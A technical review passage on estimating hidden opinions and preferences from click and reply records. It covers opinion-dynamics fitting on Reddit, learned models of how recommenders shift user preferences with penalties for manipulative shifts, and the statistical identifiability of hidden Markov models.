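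The record consists of who replied to whom and who posted where. The unknowns are everyone's starting opinion, the position and width of each community, and whether each reply brought its writer's opinion closer to the other person's or moved the two further apart. Together with the update rule, these are enough to calculate every later opinion.

The pulls and pushes are the difficult part, because a record with E replies has 2^E possible labellings. Monti and colleagues use expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between guessing hidden labels and estimating everything else. To keep it manageable, they go through the record one time step at a time:

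1. For each reply in the current step, compute the probability that it was a pull or a push, given the current estimates.
2. Adjust the starting opinions and the communities' positions to make the observed replies and posts more likely.
3. Repeat until the estimates settle, then give each reply its more probable label.
4. Update everyone's opinion accordingly and move to the next step.

They make two passes through the whole record from each of four random starting points, and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

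The first test used simulated records of 30 users over ten steps. In three of four scenarios, the average error in the starting opinions was between 0.13 and 0.16, and the method labelled almost every interaction correctly. In the fourth, the error rose to 0.34 because a wide acceptance threshold drew everyone towards the same opinion, and once people agree, their behaviour contains little evidence of where they started. For comparison, guessing 0 for everyone would give an error of 0.5 if opinions were evenly spread.

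In those tests the method had the correct thresholds. Monti and colleagues then withheld the thresholds and compared the likelihood of each record under all four scenarios. The likelihood was nearly always highest under the scenario that had generated the record, which suggested that the method could also test theories on real data.

### Ten years of Reddit

For the test on real data, the researchers followed 375 regular commenters on r/politics, a large forum for US politics, across that forum and similar communities from 2008 to 2017. The data contained about 90,000 replies and 144,000 links between users and the communities they posted in. Flipping the sign of every opinion leaves all distances between opinions unchanged, so the researchers had to decide which end of the scale was which. In the best-fitting version, they fixed r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, at 1.

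The most likely scenarios were the one with a wide acceptance threshold and one in which people mostly ignore each other. The frequent-backfire scenario was the least likely by far, and Monti and colleagues concluded that backfire is negligible among active participants in Reddit's political discussions.

The votes on posts served as a check because they were left out of the fit. Users tended to score better in communities closer to their estimated opinion, with a correlation of −0.127 between distance and score. Pairs of users in apparent conflict were also further apart than other pairs, by 0.06 at the median. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, but both effects are small. Distance accounts for under 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

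The conclusion about backfire is weaker than it sounds. For the Reddit data, Monti and colleagues set the speed of attraction to 0.001 and the speed of repulsion to 0.0001. The average user wrote about 240 replies to others in the sample. Even if all of them had backfired at the greatest possible distance, the user's opinion would have moved by only about 0.05 in ten years. So the low likelihood of the backfire scenario probably reflects who replied to whom more than anyone's opinion moving away from an opponent's.

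Some estimated positions are also strange. Monti and colleagues point out that r/SandersForPresident landed at −0.89, near the opposite end from r/The_Donald, as one would expect. But r/Conservative came out at −1.00 and r/progressive at 0.99, next to r/Republican. The two economics forums, r/Economics and r/economy, landed at 0.89 and −1.00. This may be because the scale mostly reflects which communities share posters, which only partly follows political opinion.

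### Better estimates when the model is right

Later work has mostly improved the estimation. The usual way to fit a simulation is to run it with many parameter values and keep the one whose summary statistics best match the data. *Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models* (Lenti, Monti and De Francisci Morales, 2023) compared this with maximising the likelihood directly, using a bounded confidence model with 100 users. Maximising the likelihood reduced the median error in the confidence threshold from 0.040 to 0.013. In one version, opinions were not observed directly, and the method used only yes-or-no signals, such as a partisan hashtag, and the outcome of every interaction. With at least 64 time steps, its estimates typically explained 90 per cent of the variation in starting opinions. The same model generated the data and fitted it, so these results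 show how well the method works when the analyst already has the right theory.

Lenti, Silvestri and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Variational Inference of Parameters in Opinion Dynamics Models*, divide users into leaders, whose opinions are harder to change, and followers. With 200 users, there are too many combinations of roles to try them all, so they use variational inference, which searches a simpler family of probability distributions for the one closest to the exact answer. This method assigned the wrong role to 6 per cent of users on average, compared with 22 per cent for a standard sampling method and 47 per cent for a method based on repeated simulation.

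Leaders made up only about 7 per cent of users on average, so calling everyone a follower would have done nearly as well as the method, which had a 6 per cent error. The error fell to 1.8 per cent in simulations where leaders and followers behaved differently, leaders had enough interactions and opinions had not converged. However, the method started from known initial opinions and known outcomes for every interaction, neither of which a platform has.

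Having the right model does not guarantee good estimates either. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) studied the model's two main parameters, the confidence threshold and the speed at which two people converge. They assumed that the analyst knows everyone's starting opinion, every meeting and whether each meeting had an effect. They proved that the bias in the estimated threshold then vanishes as the record grows. But the estimated speed, which an analyst needs to say how gradually people change, remained too high. When they estimated both parameters together, the likelihood sometimes had several peaks, so a search could stop at the wrong pair of values.

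### Clicks online, ratings beforehand

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' recommender has no posts, no list of who follows whom and no known click rule, so it estimates each missing piece separately.

For each user, a small neural network estimates her opinion from her recent click rate and the positions shown to all users. The positions shown to other users are included because they may affect her through her friends. A second network learns how her opinion and the position shown to her determine her click rate.

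The system must also estimate how opinions respond to recommendations. It keeps all recommendations fixed for 60 steps while opinions settle, then changes them and waits again. If it raises the position shown to one user by 0.5 and her friend's estimated opinion settles 0.05 higher, the friend's sensitivity to the first user's recommendations is about 0.1. A Kalman filter tracks all 225 sensitivities for the 15 simulated users, treating each round's change in estimated opinions as a noisy measurement of these sensitivities. Because recommendations to one user can affect another only if the two are connected, the sensitivities also provide information about the network.

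To train the first network, the system needs examples of click rates paired with true opinions. Clicks can't supply the opinions, so the system asks users for them before the recommender goes live and works from clicks alone. It shows each user a fixed, randomly chosen position for 100 steps and then asks for a rating, which it takes as the user's opinion. Chandrasekaran and colleagues collected 500 such rounds, 375 for training and 125 for testing.

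At the neutral starting position, p = 0, the estimates depend heavily on these ratings. Eight of the 15 simulated users follow the toy click rule, so they click on a neutral article half the time whatever their opinion. The other seven prefer articles close to their own view, so at p = 0 a user at 0.3 clicks as often as one at −0.3. Clicks at p = 0 therefore don't show which side a user is on, and the network has to estimate this from what it learned in the rating phase.

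After training, the estimated opinions stayed close to the true ones, and the recommender produced about 9 per cent less polarisation than a version that ignored the network. But the users were simulated, and their ratings were exactly their opinions. Interpreting a real person's rating requires its own choice model, because rating is another behaviour.

### Two theories, one record

An analyst who assumes a model of how opinions change can use friends' behaviour as evidence of a user's opinions, estimate those opinions for periods when she was silent, and forecast what she will think next. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes fitting such a model as estimating its parameters on the assumption that the model generated the data. The fitted path of opinions is therefore the most likely one if the model is true, but a different model may fit the data just as well.

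The toy reader shows that two different theories can make identical predictions. Under Rossi and colleagues' rule with the earlier weights, a reader who starts at 0.2 and receives only articles with p = 1 changes according to new x = 0.98x + 0.012. Suppose instead that articles have no effect on her, and that at each step her opinion moves 2 per cent of the way towards that of a friend, which is always 0.6. Her opinion again follows new x = 0.98x + 0.012. As long as the articles stay at p = 1, the two theories are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give every possible record of her clicks the same probability. If the system switches to p = −1, the first theory predicts that her opinion will drift towards −0.4, and the second that it will keep moving towards 0.6.

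An analyst who chose the wrong theory here would still estimate her opinion correctly at every step, and would be wrong only about why it changed and how other articles would affect it. When clicks are scarce, the estimates depend heavily on the theory, so a wrong theory distorts them too.

Forecasting is one way to expose a bad theory. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) fitted four models to early rounds of the European Social Survey, used them to predict later rounds, and compared the results with a baseline that predicted no change. The models did well on simulated data but failed on the survey. Most "froze", meaning that the fitting procedure reduced social influence until the model simply copied the previous round.

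Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that the real dynamics are incompatible with all four models. But in their simulations, when opinions changed little between rounds, even the model that had generated the data could do worse than predicting no change, and the fitting procedure also froze. Freezing can therefore result from slow change as well as from a wrong theory. The survey's respondents also differ each time, so the test applies to populations, not to the reconstructed opinions of individuals.

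Other recent work examines the theory itself. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) addresses whether the model is compatible with the data when each person has given only a few yes-or-no answers. *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model* (2026) estimates the update rule from a year of opinion changes on social media. Users tended to move towards the opinions around them, along an S-shaped curve, and how firmly they held an opinion depended on how many connections they had.

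*D-MODD* (2026) similarly measures how likely users of a large social network are to move from one opinion to another, and builds its model from those probabilities. But it first has to infer the opinions from online behaviour, so any error in that step carries over into the model. *A Social Dynamical System for Twitter Analysis* (2025) learns an update rule from tweets and interactions, but it also has no true opinion labels and has to estimate opinions from the text, so it has the same problem.

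## Can the way preferences change be learned from the same records?

A filter or an opinion model starts from a rule for how the hidden state changes, and clicks alone may never show that the rule is wrong. Carroll and colleagues do without such a rule. They keep a known choice model and train a neural network on slates and choices to make predictions that account for the dynamics. They want a company choosing between recommender policies to be able to predict how each would change users' preferences before deploying any of them. The earlier studies of preference shift that they cite assumed the dynamics in full, so the accuracy of those studies' forecasts was limited by the assumed rule.

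### Training on choices alone

As in a factor model, a preference and an item are each a list of numbers, and combining the two lists gives the item's value to the user. The preference is one part of a hidden state, which can also include what the user expects to see next. At each step, the probabilities of the next hidden state depend on the current state and the slate.

This is a hidden Markov model in which the chance of a change in preference depends on what the reader is shown. The two-opinion reader had a 5 per cent chance of switching before every article. Here, a reader at 0.2 might have a 10 per cent chance of moving to 0.6 after a supportive article and a 1 per cent chance after a hostile one. An analyst who knew these probabilities could run the usual predict-and-update recursion, using the probabilities that match each recorded slate.

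Nobody knows them for real users, so a network takes over the recursion's job. It reads the slates and choices so far and outputs a probability for each preference the user might have next. No log contains a true preference to compare this output with, but the choice model turns the output into something the log does contain:

P(choice | next slate, history) = Σᵤ P(choice | u, next slate) · P(u | history)

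where u runs over the possible preferences. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose that after a certain history the network assigns a 70 per cent probability to x = 0.6 and 30 per cent to x = 0.2. For an article with p = 1, the click formula then implies a click probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. If readers with similar histories click only 66 per cent of the time, training shifts probability from x = 0.6 to x = 0.2 until x = 0.6 has a probability of 30 per cent. To predict clicks accurately after many different histories, the network has to capture how past slates changed people's preferences. These dynamics are spread across its weights, so nobody can read them as an explicit rule.

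The output can be interpreted as preferences because the choice model is fixed. Without a fixed choice model, the middle of the network would hold numbers with no assigned meaning, like the user state in the *RecSim NG* recommender.

Even with a correct choice model, different sets of probabilities over preferences can fit the same choices. Because the click formula is a straight line in x, an even split between 0.2 and 0.6 predicts the same clicks on every article as certainty that x = 0.4. Clicks therefore can't be used to choose between these two outputs in training, although the first describes a reader who may be strongly committed and the second describes a mild supporter. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but report no trouble from it in their experiments, where they restricted the output to a weighted mix of four bell-shaped curves. That restriction suited their simulated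 users but may not suit real ones.

### Forecasts and restarts

To forecast a user's preferences under a new policy, the method extends her record with imagined steps:

1. The network reads her record and outputs probabilities for her next preference.
2. The new policy picks a slate on the basis of the same record.
3. The simulation draws a choice from that slate, using the network's probabilities and the choice model.
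4. The slate and the choice join the record, and the cycle repeats.

Averaging over many such runs gives the expected path of her preferences.

A forecast of this kind starts from people whom the old policy has already influenced. If that policy has pushed most users to an extreme, most forecasts start there too, and comparing new policies won't reveal the damage the old one did. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimate what a user would have preferred if she had been under a different policy from the start.

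Learning how preferences change takes two more networks. The first performs smoothing, which means estimating the user's initial preference from everything she did afterwards. A correction then adds the evidence from her first choice. The second network works like the forecasting network but also receives the estimated initial preference, and it learns by reconstructing real records from that starting point. One example is the reader whose opinion rose from 0.2 to 0.55 as she read supportive articles. Ideally, the method would start again from 0.2, simulate showing her hostile articles instead, and predict that her opinion would move towards −0.4.

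The restart keeps her preference but loses the rest of her hidden state. If two readers both began at 0.2, but one trusted the site and the other did not, the method would restart them in the same state. Carroll and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy here, and their estimates of alternative pasts were somewhat worse than their other estimates.

### Users who prefer what is convenient

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Preferences and items are directions on a circle. An item that points the same way as the user's preference is worth 1, an item at right angles to it is worth 0, and an item that points the opposite way is worth −1. A slate is a mixture of directions. Users' preferences start at around 130 degrees.

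The experimenters gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences. How consistently a user picks what she likes depends on where her preference lies, with one peak at 80 degrees and a much higher one at 270. When offered equal amounts of a perfect match and an item at right angles to her preference, a user at 80 degrees picks the match about 73 per cent of the time, and a user at 270 degrees about 98 per cent. A system that maximises long-run engagement therefore gains by shifting users' preferences towards 270 degrees.

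The simulated users' preferences change according to an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. After each slate, a user expects future slates to contain even more of whatever was most common in the last one. She then tends to adopt a preference that would be convenient given that expectation. She scores each candidate preference by putting 90% of the weight on satisfying her present preference and 10% on satisfying the candidate.

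The researchers trained the network on 7,500 ten-step histories and tested it on 2,500 others. It predicted the next preference and the next choice about as well as exact inference by a hidden Markov model that had the true dynamics, which is the best any method could do. That is a good result for such short records, but the task was easier than it would be with real users. The simulated users all began in the same region and changed by the same rule, so the network could learn from thousands of short histories as if they were one long record of the same kind of person.

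The network also stayed close to exact inference when Carroll and colleagues gave it a wrong choice model, though larger errors in the model reduced its accuracy more. The model was wrong about how consistently people choose in different parts of the circle. It still had the right form, with the chance of a choice rising exponentially with fit, so the test covers a fairly mild mistake. The researchers suggest that platforms could compare candidate choice models by how well each predicts held-out choices.

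In a further test, the network closely predicted the average path of 1,000 users under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues present this policy as absent from the training data, but it was fairly close to what the data contained. In half of the logs, the system showed the same evenly mixed slate as the random policy 80 per cent of the time. By chance, roughly 400 of the 7,500 logged histories would contain only that slate.

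### Safe shifts

Suppose an accurate forecast shows that a policy would shift users' preferences from 130 degrees to 270. Engagement metrics would not flag the shift, since these users would happily click on what the system then showed them. Carroll and colleagues list a few shifts they trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat large departures from these as suspect, instead of trying to define a bad shift. They concede that the list is incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

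One safe shift is no shift, which means judging everything by the user's initial preference. Another is the natural shift, the way her preference would have changed under random recommendations. These approximate an ideal in which a person could see all the available content and take it in without help. Nobody can collect data on such people, but random recommendations at least remove the policy's power to select. The method leaves open whether initial or natural preferences deserve more weight, which is a question about values.

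To measure how far a policy departs from a safe shift, they value each item a user picked under that policy twice, once by the preference she has now and once by the preference she would have had under the safe shift. The distance is the sum of the differences between the two values. Suppose the safe shift leaves her at her initial preference of 130 degrees. If the policy has moved her preference to 270 degrees and she picks an item there, the item is worth 1 by her present preference and −0.77 by her initial one, which adds 1.77 to the distance. If the policy has moved her preference only to 150 degrees and she picks an item there, that adds 0.06.

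The penalised objective is engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Each distance contains the engagement term, so after collecting terms and rescaling, the system maximises

value by current preference + a · value by initial preference + b · value by natural preference

summed over all steps. In the experiments a and b are both 1. For the user at 270 degrees whose natural preference would have been 80, the item at 270 scores 1 − 0.77 − 0.98 = −0.75, so the system now loses by serving it.

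*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) builds a general framework for this kind of problem. It replaces the single reward function in a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, with a family of reward functions, so an event's value can depend on which of a person's preferences are used to evaluate it. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change.

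### What the penalty achieved

Carroll and colleagues trained two kinds of policy, each with and without the penalty. The myopic kind maximises its objective one step at a time. The other uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to maximise the total over many steps. For the scores below, both training and evaluation used the simulated users' true dynamics. Small mismatches in the sums come from rounding.

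| Policy | By current preference | By initial preference | By natural preference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty produced 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic policy. The choices it led users to make had no overall value when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic policy pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

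With the penalty, reinforcement learning kept users much closer to both safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which few companies would consider slight. It was only 8 per cent lower than under the myopic policy.

The penalised policies were trained to maximise the same sum that appears in the last column. Their high scores therefore show that the training worked, but give little evidence about whether the sum measures something users would care about. For that, the paper relies on its plots of preferences over time, where the unpenalised policy gathers nearly everyone in one place. Most readers would probably also find this worrying, especially if the circle were a political spectrum, but this judgement is based on looking at the plots.

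On a real platform, nobody knows the true preference dynamics, so the learned model would have to both simulate users during training and supply the scores. Carroll and colleagues tried both uses, but only for the reinforcement learning policies.

| Policy | Trained on | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | True users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised | True users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
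| Unpenalised | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimated scores keep both penalised policies far above both unpenalised ones, which is the comparison that matters most. But the two penalised policies swap places, although the paper says the estimates keep the policies in the same order. A company could use the estimates to rule out a very manipulative policy, but could not trust them to choose between two fairly safe ones.

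The size of the errors is more worrying than the swap. The worst policy has a true score of 3.36 but an estimated score of 7.17. Nearly all of the difference comes from the natural-preference part, which has a true value of −1.83 and an estimate of +1.48. Under the model's estimate, the items users picked would have suited their natural preferences fairly well, but they would actually have suited them badly. The method was therefore least accurate for the most harmful policy, and the error made that policy look safer than it was.

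The training data may explain part of this. In the more varied half of the logs, the system picked the main direction of each slate at random. The chance of ten slates in a row all centring within 30 degrees of 270 is about one in 13 million. If a policy pushes steadily in one direction, its users will have histories unlike any in the logs, and the network has to extrapolate.

### The need for varied logs

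Others besides Carroll and colleagues need logs from varied policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training a video recommender on old logs by giving more weight to the recommendations that the new policy would make more often than the old one did. This works only if the old policy had some chance of showing every video that the new one would show, because the logs contain no responses to videos that were never shown.

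Platforms can add variety on purpose. The survey reports that making recommendations partly random for 5 per cent of traffic, with the total amount of data held equal, raised watch time by 0.07 per cent. Variety can also be a side effect of campaigns that temporarily show more of some category of content, which *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses. If the system had underestimated how much a user liked the category, it had been showing her too little of it to correct the estimate. Her responses during the campaign correct it, and can keep affecting her recommendations after the campaign ends.

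A brief change in exposure is less useful for learning how preferences change than for learning what they are. One week of extra cookery videos can show that someone already likes them. Finding out whether a year of these videos would make her like them more requires comparing people who had a year of them with people who did not, where the difference in exposure is unrelated to their tastes.

### Loosening the choice model

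Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified a great deal. They expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, and learning such effects might require far more data, and more varied data. They designed their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, which may not be true in every setting. They also consider the choice model a demanding requirement. A system that only forecasts behaviour would not need one, but it could not infer preferences.

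*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) relaxes that requirement. In most choice models, a user picks the item whose fixed value plus random error is highest, and the shape of the error distribution determines how the items on offer affect each other's chances of being picked. Two models may both predict that a user picks item A over item B 88 per cent of the time. When a third item, C, is added and takes 24.5 per cent of the choices, B's share is 9 per cent in one model and 5.3 per cent in the other.

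Their method learns the error distribution together with the preferences, by building it from a few S-shaped curves. They prove that enough such curves can approximate essentially any continuous error distribution on a bounded range. The errors must still be independent and follow the same distribution for every item, which excludes models where similar items have correlated errors.

In simulations, 500 users each made up to 500 choices from random slates of four items. When the true errors did not have the shape that the standard exponential model assumes, that model still predicted choices from slates of four almost as well as the correct model, with a loss of 1.062 against 1.056. But it was much less accurate at predicting what the same users would pick from the whole stock. On a measure where zero means a perfect match, it scored 1.49, compared with 0.35 for the correct model and 0.46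 for the learned model.

This weakens the suggestion that prediction errors on recorded choices will expose a wrong choice model. A gap of 0.006 is detectable with enough data, but it gives little warning of how wrong the model will be about slates unlike the recorded ones, which are what matter when the policy changes. Krause and Oosterhuis also keep preferences fixed throughout. A real person's preferences would probably change over 500 choices, so it is unclear how well the method would combine with learned preference dynamics.

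Estimating the positions of items raises a similar problem. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the network was given every item's position on the circle, but a platform usually has to estimate such positions from the same clicks. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), which models effects such as growing to like what is familiar, warns that changes in users may bias those estimates. If people who watch cookery videos gradually take up travel videos, a system that assumes fixed tastes may treat the two kinds of video as similar. The paper leaves fitting its models to real records for future work.

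### Attempts on real records

Learning the dynamics from data is still the less common approach. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reviews models of how recommendations affect people and names only two examples of this approach outside recommender design, the work of Carroll and colleagues and a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues that mostly concerns shifts with outside causes.

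Lankireddy and colleagues study a recommender that treats preferences as fixed, although its recommendations shift users' preferences towards the recommended items. Under certain conditions, it still learns the population's preferences correctly. It can also polarise those preferences, especially if it rarely tries new recommendations. A system can therefore estimate preferences accurately without having any information about how much it shaped them.

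Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past*, learn one simple kind of preference change without assuming a formula for it. Each person chooses repeatedly between two options, and the chance of choosing an option depends on its share of that person's past choices. The only assumption about this relationship is that a larger share never lowers the chance. They prove that the error of their estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of people, so halving it takes eight times as many people.

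Their model has no slates and no hidden preference, and it treats all users as alike. The last assumption can make preferences appear to change when they don't. Suppose half of the users choose the first option with probability 0.8 every time, and the other half with probability 0.2. Nobody's preference changes, but the fitted curve still rises steeply, because a user's past choices indicate which half they belong to.

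Cai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference*, used real logs to test whether showing someone one story makes her more likely to click on another. The logs included 98 million recommendations to 750,000 users of Microsoft News. Within a short period, they compared people who had already seen the first story on their screens with people who had not, matching people with similar click rates, both overall and for that category of news. The two groups had significantly different click rates in 41 per cent of comparisons before these adjustments and in 8 per cent afterwards.

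Among stories with overlapping readerships, showing one raised the click rate on the other in 57 per cent of pairs. The average rise was 0.75 percentage points, on a site where people click on about 4 per cent of what they see. For pairs in the same category, the figures were 66 per cent and 1.24 points. Cai and colleagues conclude that recommendations on the site unavoidably narrow people's interests. That is too strong, because the effect was absent in 43 per cent of pairs. They also treat every click as a preference, but someone who has read the first report on a trial may click on the second because she can now follow it, even if she likes crime news no more than before.

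*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to the method of Carroll and colleagues on a real platform. It models the viewing of two million American Netflix subscribers over 35 days. A network estimates each person's current preference from their viewing history, and an exponential choice model turns that preference into the chance of watching each of about 7,000 titles, or nothing, on a given day. The model gives titles a bonus for a prominent place on the page, and separates this bonus from taste using small random variations that the recommender makes in order to learn.

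Zielnicki and colleagues then checked the model against a five-week experiment in which Netflix gave certain kinds of title more prominence and others less, in eight groups of about a million people. The model's predictions of where viewing would go correlated at 0.86 with what happened. They also simulated other policies, and estimated that random recommendations would have reduced engagement by 16 per cent, a list of the most popular titles by 12 per cent, and the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier by 4 per cent.

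Compared with a simulation, this is much stronger evidence that a model of this form can predict how real people respond to different recommendations. However, the experiment tested what people watched when the page changed, not whether their preferences had changed. In the model, a title that someone sees but ignores doesn't affect her later preference. When the estimated preference changes after she watches a documentary, the film may have given her a new taste or revealed one she already had. Zielnicki and colleagues note that economists have worked on separating these two explanations since the early 1980s, and say that they are more interested in tracking how preferences evolve.

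## When do the records settle the answer?

It is hard to know whether a documentary gave someone a new taste or revealed an old one, partly because the records are short and noisy. More data reduces that problem, but it cannot separate observationally equivalent explanations. For example, either the articles or a friend might be drawing the reader's opinion towards 0.6, and while the articles stay the same, more clicks cannot help the analyst tell which. Some equivalences are harmless because a system would treat the user the same way under either explanation, but others would lead it to do opposite things depending on which explanation it accepted.

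### Three changes that leave every click the same

A factor model represents a user and an item as vectors (lists of numbers) u and v, and the item's score is u·v. If a viewer is at (0.8, 0.6), a comedy at (1, 0) and a drama at (0, 1), the comedy scores 0.8 and the drama 0.6. Rotating all three vectors by 90 degrees, which changes (a, b) into (−b, a), moves the viewer to (−0.6, 0.8), the comedy to (0, 1) and the drama to (−1, 0), but the scores stay the same. This holds for any rotation R, since (Ru)·(Rv) = u·v.

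Platforms refit such models as new items arrive. If the March and June fits have different rotations, the viewer's first number may go from 0.8 to −0.6 although her taste has not changed. An analyst can avoid this false drift by comparing scores instead of vectors, or by holding the vectors of some items fixed from one fit to the next. Fixing them assumes that those items appeal to people in the same way in June as in March. If one of them is a comedy whose star is disgraced in May, viewers will seem to have lost some of their taste for comedy.

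A different ambiguity affects the logit choice model, which is the exponential choice model from earlier sections. With two items on offer, a person picks A over B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b)))

where a and b are the values she places on the items, and β is her decisiveness, meaning how reliably she picks the one she values more. If the values differ by 1 and β is 2, she picks A 88 per cent of the time. She does the same if they differ by 2 and β is 1, because only the product matters. Suppose her choices of A rise from 73 per cent to 88. The product has doubled from 1 to 2, but she may like A more than before, or she may just be choosing more carefully. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the analyst knows the whole choice model, including decisiveness.

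The records still show the order of her preferences, since she picks the item she values more over half the time whenever β is positive. An order is often enough for a recommender. Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson (2026), in *Latent Order Bandits*, consider groups whose members agree on which film genres are best but rate them on different scales. A method that requires everyone in a group to have the same average ratings would need a new group for each scale. Their method starts with only the possible orders, discards those that a user's ratings contradict, and tries only items that could come top in a remaining order. In experiments where users shared a scale, it performed about as well as methods given the exact average ratings, and it performed better than them where users did not. But a system that has to decide whether a user's liking for something has grown still needs the scale.

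The toy reader's click probability, 1/2 + xp/2, stays the same if the analyst flips the sign of every opinion and every article position, because each product xp is unchanged. The way opinions change doesn't reveal the correct signs either, because flipping the starting opinion, the current opinion and the article flips the next opinion too. An analyst who estimates the articles' positions from clicks therefore cannot tell which end of the scale is "for". Knowing which side one article is on is enough to determine this, which is why Monti and colleagues fixed r/The_Donald at 1. The recommendations would be the same even with the labels swapped, since supporters would still get supportive articles.

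Stretching the scale is less harmless. Suppose no reader's opinion ever goes beyond 0.5 in either direction, and the analyst doubles every opinion and halves every article position. The click probabilities are again unchanged. To reproduce the drift as well, the analyst has to raise the weight of the articles in the dynamics from 0.01 to 0.04, and would conclude that readers hold views twice as strong and are four times as easy to influence. The three weights now add up to 1.03, but Rossi and colleagues' rule requires them to add up to 1. That assumption about how opinions change excludes the analyst's conclusion and so determines how strong the opinions are.

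### Three clicks in a row

Assumptions about change can settle much more than that. Suppose all the articles are alike, and a reader switches between two hidden states, each with its own click rate, and is equally likely to switch in either direction. The true click rates are 60 and 80 per cent, and the chance s of a switch before each article is 5 per cent, but the analyst knows none of these numbers. The reader's overall click rate of 70 per cent is consistent with any two rates that average 70 per cent.

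The order of the clicks contains more information. A state usually lasts from one article to the next, so neighbouring clicks are slightly correlated, and the correlation fades with distance. If h is half the gap between the two click rates, the covariances are

one article apart: h² × (1 − 2s) = 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0090

two articles apart: h² × (1 − 2s)² = 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081

The analyst can measure both covariances. Dividing 0.0081 by 0.0090 gives 0.9, so s is 5 per cent. Dividing 0.0090 by 0.9 gives 0.01, so h is 0.1 and the click rates are 60 and 80 per cent. Runs of three consecutive responses were enough to recover everything except which state to label as the first.

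Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove a general version of this result. Three consecutive observations determine how people respond in each hidden state and how likely they are to move between states, up to relabelling, under these conditions:

- The analyst knows the number of states.
- The response probabilities of the states are linearly independent, so that no state's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'.
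- The transition matrix, which is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, has full rank, so that no row is a weighted combination of the others.

The proof uses the fact that the three observations are independent given the middle state. The probabilities of all possible triples form a three-way table, and a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal gives conditions under which there is only one way to split such a table into separate states.

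Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, had already applied Kruskal's theorem to hidden Markov models. Their result holds for almost all values of the probabilities, and the number of consecutive responses it requires depends on how many outcomes each response can have. A click has two outcomes, so a model with r states requires 2r − 1 consecutive responses, which is three for two states and 39 for twenty. If each response is a pick from four items, seven are enough for twenty states.

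*Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister, 2014) relaxes the condition on responses, requiring only that no two states have identical response probabilities. It shows that the data then also determine the number of states.

The rank condition fails if the reader's state is drawn afresh before every article. Then s is 50 per cent, the factor 1 − 2s is zero, and the analyst can recover only the average click rate. The hidden states are therefore recoverable only because they last, which also makes them easier to track. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) likewise attributes the identifiability of such models to their structure over time, and notes that results this general are not available for independent observations.

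States that look alike cause another failure. When all articles have p = 1, the persuaded reader and the busy reader both click 60 per cent of the time. Alexandrovich and colleagues show that if both states also lead to the other states with the same probabilities, a model that merges them would produce exactly the same record.

Even when the conditions hold, the theorems assume unlimited data. In the two-state example, the correlation between responses is 0.043 one article apart and 0.039 two apart, and distinguishing these with reasonable confidence takes more than 400,000 responses. At eleven articles apart the correlation is about 0.015, and distinguishing that from 0.043 takes about 10,000. Stretches of three consecutive responses are enough in principle, but using longer stretches greatly reduces the number of responses needed.

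### What a hidden state means

The analyst learns from the two-state record that the reader occasionally switches between a state with a click rate of 60 per cent and one with a click rate of 80 per cent. The result doesn't show whether the 60 per cent state is a milder opinion, a busy week or a bad mood. Relabelling the states leaves the model unchanged, so the analyst needs other information to identify them, such as known article positions, a choice model that links opinions to clicks, or the reader's answer to a direct question.

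The theorems also assume a single transition matrix, but in Carroll and colleagues' model the matrix depends on the slate. Statisticians call such a model an input-output hidden Markov model. *An Adaptive Learning Approach to Multivariate Time Forecasting in Industrial Processes* (2024) uses one to describe a production process, where inputs such as the calendar and the product on the line can affect both the next hidden state and the measurements. For a reader the input is the slate, so the analyst needs a separate transition matrix for each kind of slate.

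A more serious problem is that the recommender policy uses past clicks to choose the next slate. If clicking on one article leads to a more extreme one, the click both reflects the reader's state and directly affects the next response. The three responses are then no longer independent given the middle state, so the proof fails.

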